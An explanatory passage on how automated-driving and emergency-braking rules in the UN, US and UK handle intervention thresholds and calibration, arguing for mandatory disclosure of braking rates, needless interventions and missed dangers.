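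UN negotiators finished the text of a wider regulation on automated driving, number 185, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It relies heavily on a safety case, which is the maker's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. In the United States, NHTSA plans to ask for comments on how to assess automated driving. The Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule* describes repeatable tests of driving skills, along with measures to predict and track safety outcomes.

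### Thresholds and calibration

The US standard, UN Regulations 152 and 157, and the British Act do not require makers to state the probability at which their cars intervene or to show that the cars' predicted probabilities are calibrated. The US standard requires AEB to act when a collision is "imminent". Makers asked NHTSA to define the word, but it refused, saying the word has its plain meaning. NHTSA also removed the word from one test requirement to make clear that the tests do not assess when the brakes come on.

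Regulators have good reasons not to set one probability threshold for every car. The right value depends on the car's speed and shape and on how braking would affect people behind it. Some systems don't calculate a probability at all. A maker could also meet a single legal threshold by changing how its software calculates the probability, without changing when the car brakes.

A duty to disclose would avoid most of these problems. A maker could report how often its cars brake per million miles, what share of those interventions it judges needless, and what share of real dangers its cars miss. If its software uses probabilities, it could also report how often the predicted collisions happen in test drives with the brakes disconnected. NHTSA has already asked Daimler for similar information, but only after opening an investigation into its trucks. Asking the same questions before cars go on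 sale would let regulators compare systems before drivers discover the differences themselves.
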